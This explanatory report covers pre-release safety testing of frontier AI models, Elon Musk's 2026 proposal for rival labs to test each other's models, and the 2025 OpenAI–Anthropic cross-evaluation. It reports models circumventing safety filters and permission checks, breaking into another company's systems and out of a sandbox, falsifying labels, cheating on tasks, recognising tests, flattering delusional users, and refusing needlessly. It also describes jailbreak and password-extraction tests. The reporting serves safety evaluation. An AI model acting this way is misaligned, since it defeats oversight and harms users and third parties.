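# Voluntary peer evaluation of unreleased AI models between rival labs, and the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing

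## How a new AI model is tested before release, and who gets to see it

Peer evaluation is safety testing of one AI developer's model by a competing developer. In 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, proposed that the leading AI companies test one another's frontier models before release. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Unreleased models are those the developer has not yet offered to customers, including saved versions of models still in training.

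The companies that build frontier models, known as "labs", already test them in-house before release and give a few outsiders access as well. The lab mostly decides how much an outsider sees and for how long, and this varies a lot from one launch to the next.

### From training to launch

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, is a useful example of the process because its system card is more than 200 pages long. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving harmful help.

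According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), engineers take "snapshots" of the model at various points in training, and several versions exist at the same time. One of them, the "helpful-only" version, has no safeguards. Testers need a version like this because when a model refuses a question about nerve agents, they can't tell whether it knows the answer.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes internal assessment as typically having two stages. Staff first measure what the model could do, then judge whether the mitigations are good enough for those abilities. For the first stage, Anthropic uses thresholds it wrote down in advance. A model crosses the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could stand in for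 the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was above the lower threshold and below the higher one.

A third threshold covers models that could automate AI research. Recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of the automated tasks, so Anthropic did not run them. It relied mainly on the experience of its staff, who worked with the model every day and did not find it close to replacing them.

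Tests for misbehaviour run alongside tests for dangerous ability. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitored it while employees used it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outsider querying the model for a week could not have found these cases, because they came from a large volume of real work inside the company.

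Testing can now stop a model before a lab's own employees use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. For its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use, then restricted its use for a period before giving more employees access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

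The developer then decides which safeguards to apply. Anthropic released the same model with two sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. The choice of safeguards depends partly on the model's measured ability. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was substantially worse than the stronger Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic let it search source code for such vulnerabilities at all access levels, which Fable 5 did not allow at the time.

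A developer can release a model in stages. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access to an unreleased model. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access gives the tester a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. In practice, some differences within black-box access matter as much as the differences between the three levels.

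The most limited access a lab can give evaluators is a standard programming interface (API) with the safeguards on and a cap on the number of queries. Evaluators can then see roughly what a customer will get and check whether simple tricks defeat the safeguards. However, they can't measure how capable the model is without the safeguards, and the cap may leave them too few runs for a statistically significant result.

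Rare behaviour illustrates the second problem, because a tester with few runs is likely to miss it. Apollo Research is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests models but neither builds frontier models nor belongs to a government. It found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. At that rate, a tester limited to 100 runs has about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A 95% chance requires roughly 1,760 runs.

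With the safeguards off, the tester can measure the ability itself. OpenAI gave the evaluator METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and a "railfree" version without safeguards (METR, 2026). It makes sense to ask for both, since a tester can't use the unguarded version to check whether the safeguards will hold.

A low score can still mislead if the model is not making a full effort, and reading the model's reasoning can help evaluators detect this. Current models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and labs normally hide the raw version from customers. METR had an AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

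Access to a model's reasoning may be becoming less useful. OpenAI measured how often its models could follow an instruction about the form or content of their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. On reasoning of comparable length, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. A model that can change its reasoning on request could in principle make that reasoning look harmless.

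Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. Testers can use it to check whether a little extra training removes the model's refusals or brings out an ability they hadn't found by prompting, but it can't show how the model behaves without that training.

The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer. They also allow white-box work, in which a tester examines the activations (the values inside the network as it runs) for signs of things the model never writes down. Anthropic did this kind of analysis itself on Mythos 5.1 to check how far it could trust its alignment tests, which test whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Even a tester with complete access to the weights learns little about how a lab trains, monitors and contains its models.

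Outside evaluators need documents from the developer and access to its staff. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied less on METR's own tests than on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR also used a source it was not free to disclose, so readers cannot fully retrace how it reached its view. Outsiders mostly have to trust the information a developer gives them. Checking it would require access to live internal systems, which most third-party evaluations have not had, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

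METR thinks this will matter more with time. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior was fairly easy to spot. If a later model shows less of it, training may have fixed the problem or may have taught the model to evade monitoring. METR says ordinary pre-release testing cannot show which happened. One proposed solution is to use embedded evaluators, who are outsiders given lasting, employee-like access inside a lab.

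### Who tests, and for how long

The developer does most of the testing, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos 5.1. Two government bodies have also tested many recent models: America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Third-party evaluators test models too, and most of them specialize. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models work on their own, Apollo looks for deception, SecureBio covers biology and Irregular covers cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular among the outside testers of GPT-5.5.

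Outside testing can reveal problems. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it publicly.

Access depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 but declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. The depth of access can also vary between evaluators of the same model. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but Apollo could not.

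The lab may also have some control over what the outsider publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free access and computing credits from the labs, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

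*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists publicly disclosed figures, up to April 2026, for how long testers have had with models before release. An AI model did much of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures deserve a little caution, but most entries quote the original document. The table adds two launches from September 2026.

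| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
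| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |

METR's testing windows were getting longer for a while, and the one for GPT-5 looked like progress. The 2026 figures don't continue that trend, although they come from different testers doing different jobs, and many launches have no published figure. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. GPT-5's comes closest, since METR first got access four weeks before launch.

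When the testing window is short, an evaluator may decline to give any formal assessment, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first version on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26, and the model launched on February 5. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time.

### What the testers complain about

By July 2026, several testers had told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its cap.

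Harder tests can also be expensive to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to make a harder cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators get short windows and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary. They depend on the companies' goodwill, so "you have to stay on their good side". Staffing is another cause, since companies have to keep an unfinished model running for outsiders at the busiest point of a launch, while engineers are still rebuilding the systems underneath it.

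Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has a different objection. He argues that testing just before launch comes too late. A capable model that does not behave as intended can do harm during training or internal tests, and something similar had just happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

Even with generous access, evaluators would still have to deal with models that cheat on tests by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. METR detected more such cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

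METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures gave about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

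Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In Apollo's evaluation of Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. This makes Astra's low rate of false labels, 17 in 10,000 runs compared with 36 in 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less reassuring. According to OpenAI, Apollo's view was that with so much recognition and so short a testing window, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

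Bad results are hard to interpret for the same reason. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked that out, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. UK AISI was still running experiments to find out whether that was the case.

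More realistic tests might help, and the developer has the best material for them. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model, a kind of test that outsiders can't build without the lab's internal records. It found signs of test recognition in 9.6% of the tasks, though this figure isn't strictly comparable with Apollo's because the tasks differ.

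Quite a few people outside a lab see its models before release. Besides the official testers, nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 and gave feedback on real uses, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Among the safety testers, Microsoft has been the closest to a competitor, though it is also OpenAI's largest investor. Its specialists spent several weeks attacking versions of GPT-5. The other frontier labs are not among the regular testers, although they have the computing power, staff and test suites that the evaluators say they themselves lack.

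## Elon Musk's 2026 proposal that rival labs test each other's models

Musk made the proposal in two interviews, in July and September 2026. In the first he talked mostly about timing and the role of governments, and in the second about who would test and with what. He was answering questions on the spot both times, so he may have left some gaps in the proposal only because nobody asked about them.

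### The July version

The first version of Musk's proposal comes from *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), which The Economist published on July 23. CNA reported that Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, recorded the interview on July 20, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

Musk wanted the leading AI companies to hold a call about safety and security every few weeks. He also wanted competitors to get early access to any new model "far more intelligent than anything that already exists", with a week or two to test it for harmful effects and recommend fixes. He thought a week might be enough. Rivals would send queries "via an API or something", without receiving the model itself.

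As a last step, rivals that judged a model very dangerous would inform the government, which would limit its release if the developer then did nothing about the danger. Musk wanted Chinese labs to take part, so the warning could go to Washington or Beijing, as Asianet Newsable noted.

Musk had already raised the idea with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in a conversation that lasted several hours. On July 14 Hassabis published his own plan for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, one of several plans listed in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Musk described peer testing as the quick, easy step that could come first. He had apparently not yet raised it with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Musk has a long legal dispute with Sam Altman of OpenAI, but said that "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

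### The September version

Musk returned to the idea on September 14, by video link, at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by a technology podcast. This time he named the participants: xAI (his own AI company, now part of SpaceX), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the leading Chinese companies. Each would run its test harness on the others' models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, which relays a CNBC report. A test harness is the software that gives a model test tasks and tools and scores the results.

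Musk's argument had shifted from officials' ignorance to developers' blind spots. He said that a lab testing its own model is grading its own homework and will always miss something. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, which includes an abridged transcript in Chinese, he also compared the developer to an author who no longer sees the errors in a manuscript. He worried, too, that labs tune their models to particular tests, so that the models get better at passing without getting safer. Harnesses from several companies would help with both problems. He conceded that the method was imperfect but claimed that it would dramatically raise the chances of finding problems.

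Musk also suggested that labs make their testing tools open source. He thought access logs would expose a rival that used the tests to copy a model, and he pointed to film ratings as a precedent for an industry checking itself. Congress might create a regulator later, but the labs could start testing each other straight away.

Musk considered China's participation essential, according to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026). He thought China would probably agree, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze*.

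None of xAI's rivals had agreed to the proposal when La Tercera and StartupCafe published their accounts. The weekend before he spoke, Musk had backed Amodei's call for slower development by posting "Dario is right", but he now explained that he had meant Amodei's view of the danger, not any particular remedy.

Meanwhile, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had said in September that his company had been working with the other two labs, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on safety for several weeks. Lehane did not list xAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) then reported that those two companies had dropped a deal to probe each other's models after it reached the contracts stage. The dropped deal suggests that even labs willing to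 negotiate peer testing find it hard to sign an agreement, though neither development amounts to a reply to Musk.

xAI is also outside the Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. They do not share unreleased models with one another either, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, points out.

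### Do competitors know more than officials?

Musk told The Economist that someone in government who lacks deep technical understanding and isn't working at the frontier will struggle to know whether a developer should release a model. Rival labs work at the frontier. They also have a commercial reason to look hard for faults, which is why he thinks they "can keep each other honest".

Musk cited the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as evidence, arguing that Amazon had spotted the risk and the government had not. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 as a safeguarded version of its Mythos model. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) that they said gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials and then to the Treasury secretary.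 The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day, and Anthropic took both offline that evening, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Some of the record supports him. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within about two days of the launch.

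But officials knew more than Musk suggested. Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos-class models had superhuman hacking skills, so Amazon discovered only a way around the safeguards, not the ability itself. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Governments also have their own testers, such as UK AISI, which ran the simulated hacking exercises in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets.

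People also disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models would have given the same help. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any normal defender would ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The dispute was mainly about how much help with security work is too much, which people can't learn from the technical work of building frontier models.

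I think this is the weakest part of Musk's division of labour.

A developer will usually fix a fault it accepts is real, so the cases that reach the government would mostly be ones where the developer thinks its rival is wrong. Officials would have to choose between the technical claims of two companies with money at stake, which is harder than the judgment Musk says they can't make.

The argument that rivals have a motive to find faults has a problem too, because they also gain from exaggerating small ones. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning ran against its financial interest and was more believable. A warning from xAI about an OpenAI model would not have that advantage, especially while Musk and Altman are fighting in court. Labs that all have to pass each other's reviews might instead learn to go easy on one another.

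### What Musk left open

Musk did not say how many queries rivals could send "via an API", whether they could read the model's reasoning, or whether they would get a version without safeguards. Rivals could still look for jailbreaks like Amazon's with the safeguards on, but if they were off, the developer would be giving seven or eight competitors something close to an unrestricted hacking tool before deciding whether to release the safeguarded version to the public.

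Chinese participation makes this harder. The June export controls required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Under controls like these, a Chinese lab would need approval to test an American model, and American rivals would have to keep their foreign staff away from it.

A scheme also needs a rule for which models to test. Musk's July condition, that the model be far more intelligent than anything available, would spare the labs a lot of work on minor updates. However, a rival can't ask to test a model it has never heard of, so the developer would have to decide whether its own model qualified. The condition would also exempt some important models. According to Axios, Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, reached frontier-level performance with open weights that anyone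 can download and modify. Musk placed it close behind Fable, so it would probably have escaped review, even though nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. In September, he seems to have dropped the condition and spoke only of testing before release.

Labs keep changing a model until shortly before launch, and Musk did not say which version rivals would test. If the developer retrains the model to fix a fault that rivals report, the retrained model may have new faults, and someone has to decide whether to restart the week of testing.

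Under the July version, rivals could warn about a model, and only a government could stop its launch. Musk thought the US government should have that power, but an executive order signed in June included no mechanism for it, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026). The administration instead used export controls on Fable and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond. An expert quoted in the same article called the controls "very poorly suited" to the purpose. A working scheme would need to give developers a set time to answer a warning and define what counts as an adequate answer.

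The proposal would also need someone to settle disputes before they reach the government. In the Fable case, Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about severity and had no neutral body to turn to, so the dispute went to the White House by telephone. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

Musk described the testing as private and did not say what the labs would publish. If they published nothing, customers would not know that a rival had warned of a problem, and the developer could ignore the warning with little consequence. If reviewers could publish whatever they liked, they could use a safety report to attack a competitor's product. Labs are already wary of what evaluators publish, even when those evaluators sell no competing model. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets,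 according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The proposal's largest gap is in the period before release. In September Musk cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for peer testing, but Hobbhahn's objection that testing just before launch comes too late applies to peer testing as well. To catch problems like the break-in, rivals would need access before the developer's own staff used the model with tools. The model would still be changing then, and the developer would have the most to lose by showing it. The regular calls might help a little, since labs could use them to warn each other about incidents during training, but Musk did not say that they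 would have to.

### Would rivals find many more problems?

To test Musk's claim about the chances of finding problems, suppose eight labs take part, which is the number on his list if it includes three Chinese companies. Each model then has seven reviewers, and if every lab releases one model, the labs carry out 8 × 7 = 56 reviews. Adding a fourth Chinese company raises the total to 72. The work would also bunch up. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released models within about a month in the summer of 2026. Those releases alone would have required 28 reviews if every release qualified for review.

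Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault in a model and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound one. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss the fault is 0.7ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. For a sound model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would vary with the fault and the reviewer.

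| Reviewers | Fault found, independent reviewers | Fault found, shared blind spot | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 10% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 19% |
| 7 | 92% | 50% | 30% |

If the reviewers are independent, Musk is right, and seven of them find the fault about three times as often as one does. But they also raise at least one false alarm on about 30% of models without the fault. If one model in ten has the fault, only about a quarter of the models they flag have it.

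The labs could choose to act only when two reviewers report the same fault. If any two false alarms count as a match, this rule would cut the false alarm rate on sound models from 30% to about 4%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a real fault from 92% to 67%. For some alarms, it would be better to have other labs try to reproduce the finding. A reviewer who finds a jailbreak can pass on the prompts, and another lab can check in an afternoon whether they work. That would show whether the jailbreak exists, though Amazon and Anthropic could still have disagreed about whether it mattered.

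These figures depend mostly on the assumption that the labs' tests are independent, which is doubtful because labs use many of the same public benchmarks and hire from one another. The third column of the table shows what could happen if half of all faults are invisible to every lab's tests and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of the others. A single reviewer still finds 30% of faults, but seven reviewers find only 50%, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the first few.

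Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as Apollo found with Astra, and this could create such a blind spot. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could get past all seven reviewers. Musk's suggestion that labs open-source their testing tools could make this worse, because the labs would come to use the same tests and developers could train their models to pass them. But good shared tools would also help the weaker reviewers, so the net effect is hard to predict.

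More reviewers help catch rare behaviour even if they all run the same test. One tester with 100 runs has about a 16% chance of catching Astra's false data labels, while seven such testers together have about a 70% chance. OpenAI could get the same benefit by running the task 700 times itself, so this is an argument for more testing, not specifically for testing by rivals.

Musk's comparison with homework also leaves out the outsiders who already test many models. If the developer and three outside testers each have the same 30% chance of finding the fault, they find it 76% of the time before any rival gets involved. Adding seven independent rivals raises this to 98%. With the shared blind spot, the same seven rivals raise the figure only from 49% to 50%. How much rivals improve the chance of finding problems therefore depends much more on how different their tests are than on how many rivals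 take part.

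## The 2025 exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Two of the labs on Musk's list had tried a form of peer evaluation a year before he proposed it. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. All the models were already on the market, so the exchange shows that rivals can test each other's released models, but not that either lab would give the other access to an unreleased one.

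### How the labs set it up

Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while the other two are general-purpose models that answer directly. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. GPT-5 came out in August, too late to be included.

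Both labs tested the models through the public API. Each lab relaxed some of the filters outside its own models that would have interrupted the other's tests, according to Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). The models kept their refusal training. The results describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and filters.

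The labs had slightly unequal access to each other's models. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted passages of it in its report (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic had to leave out any test that relies on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not suit the interface o3-pro needed.

The two companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo helped arrange the exercise, and Apollo had also helped OpenAI design its tests for deception. Otherwise, the labs mostly used their existing tests, with few changes.

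| Tester | Test | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auditing agent | About 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns |
| Anthropic | Open-ended investigator | 50 investigations per model, about 100 turns each |
| Anthropic | Hand-built scenarios, including blackmail | 100 samples per result |
| Anthropic | SHADE-Arena (sabotage) | A harmless task and a secret harmful one, with a second model watching |
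| OpenAI | Instruction conflicts | Attempts to extract a secret or override standing instructions |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each, plus a tutoring test |
| OpenAI | Invented facts | Questions about people and general knowledge, without web search |
| OpenAI | Deception | 13 scenarios, 100 runs each |

### Instruction conflicts and jailbreaks

Developers usually give a model a system message, a set of standing instructions that should take priority over anything the user types. OpenAI put a password in the system message and tried to trick the models into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini, but they still made some odd mistakes. In one case, Opus 4 identified the trick and concluded that it should return nothing, then printed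 the password while explaining why.

The Claude models also did best, slightly ahead of o3, when a user pushed against the standing instructions over several messages. But human testers had developed those messages by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI reused them unchanged. Attacks designed for one model's weaknesses can easily miss another's, so this test probably favoured Claude.

The scoring also counted some good behaviour as failure. For example, one system message told the models to speak only in poems. When the user described a friend having what sounded like a severe allergic reaction, every model stopped using verse and gave direct advice.

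In the main jailbreak test, the reasoning models from both labs resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more often. Claude's main weakness was that it sometimes answered a harmful question when the user put it in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. OpenAI's o3 resisted these questions better, though o4-mini answered one by explaining how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors with forged records.

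Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader's mistakes. In one example, a landlord who disliked babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused to help him discriminate, but failed Opus 4 even though it listed lawful criteria and told him to apply them to everyone.

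Errors like this affected every model but were more common for Claude. A grader built at one lab may not suit the way another lab's models decline requests, which is a problem for any scheme in which labs send warnings about their rivals. Here the tester caught the mistake by reading the transcripts, but a week of pre-release testing might not leave time for that.

In the tutoring test, OpenAI told the models to guide a student through a maths problem without giving the answer. OpenAI's reasoning models did very well, and so did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. The most effective attack was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching, and it fooled all but one of the models.

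OpenAI's models can also take a separate developer message, which Claude does not support. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison to keep the conditions similar, so its models took the test without a protection its customers could use.

### Invented facts and refusals

OpenAI next tested how often models invent facts, or hallucinate. It asked for details about real people, such as birth dates and spouses, and counted an answer as a hallucination if any detail was wrong. The Claude models hallucinated very rarely, but they refused to answer almost ten times as often as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more wrong ones. GPT-4o did best overall.

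A second test used short general-knowledge questions. Both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions. On music questions, Opus 4 refused 62% and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. When they answered, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. OpenAI had turned off web search for both tests. With search on, the questions were almost trivial for current models.

OpenAI took Claude's refusals as a sign that the models knew when they were unsure. Another of its results makes this less clear, because o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on the general-knowledge test.

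In a hypothetical example, o3 answers 100 questions and a Claude model answers only 30 of them, and each gets half of its answers right. Claude makes 15 errors instead of 50, which is better for anyone who would act on a wrong answer, but it also gives 35 fewer correct answers. If Claude had mostly declined the questions it would have got wrong, its answers should have been more accurate than o3's, unless it knew fewer of the facts to begin with.

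Anthropic tested for needless refusals in high-stakes scenarios and found o3 the most cautious model. About 4% of o3's transcripts scored high for such refusals, compared with less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. In one scenario, o3, acting as a security assistant, refused even to review a requirements document. Each lab found that the other's model refused too much, and both were probably right, because they measured different kinds of refusal.

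### Misuse and flattery

Most of Anthropic's results on misuse and flattery came from its auditing agent, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4. The agent plays the user and makes up the setting, including any files and tools. Another Claude model then scores the conversation, usually without being told which model it is judging. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, though clear differences between models are more informative.

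GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests if the system message encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs and on planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. Opus 4 gave much of the same help but tended to need a more elaborate excuse, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were more careful. Anthropic did not test the filters that OpenAI runs outside its models, which might have blocked some of these responses in practice.

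In one conversation, the agent played a partner at a wealth management firm who wanted more fee income. GPT-4.1 proposed moving a 68-year-old widow's cautious portfolio into high-fee investments, including leveraged funds. It then helped write a reassuring explanation for her.

The agent had instructions to test something else in that conversation, whether the model would protect its goals from an update. The summary Claude wrote afterwards also overstates the increase in annual fees. It gives the increase as more than 3 percentage points, but the figures beside it, from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%, give at most about 2.2 points. In the transcript, GPT-4.1 had reached 3 points only by adding other kinds of fee. The error doesn't change the verdict on GPT-4.1, but Anthropic used summaries like this one, together with its own reading, to assess thousands of conversations.

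Anthropic also ran a second agent, based on Sonnet 4, which looked for problems on its own, without starting scenarios. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse in these tests, but o3 did no better than the Claude models. Its lead on misuse therefore appeared only in the first agent's tests.

Only Anthropic tested for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. It concluded that every model except o3 struggled with this to some degree. But o3 was sometimes sycophantic too. It went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed her oncologist was poisoning her, and never expressed doubt as the story grew to include several murders and organised crime.

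The more serious cases, in which a model encouraged someone who seemed delusional, were most common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models usually began by pushing back and suggesting help, but became encouraging after the simulated user ignored this for a few turns. GPT-4.1 praised the courage of a user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication and thought a friend could put out streetlights by walking under them. A tester who asked each question only once would probably miss this pattern, but long conversations quickly use up queries when their number is capped.

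### Deception and sabotage

OpenAI tested whether models under pressure would misbehave and then lie about it. In one scenario, it gave the model an impossible programming task to see whether it would claim to have succeeded. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deception. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did similarly poorly. OpenAI had tested almost all the scenarios on its own smaller reasoning models while developing them, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

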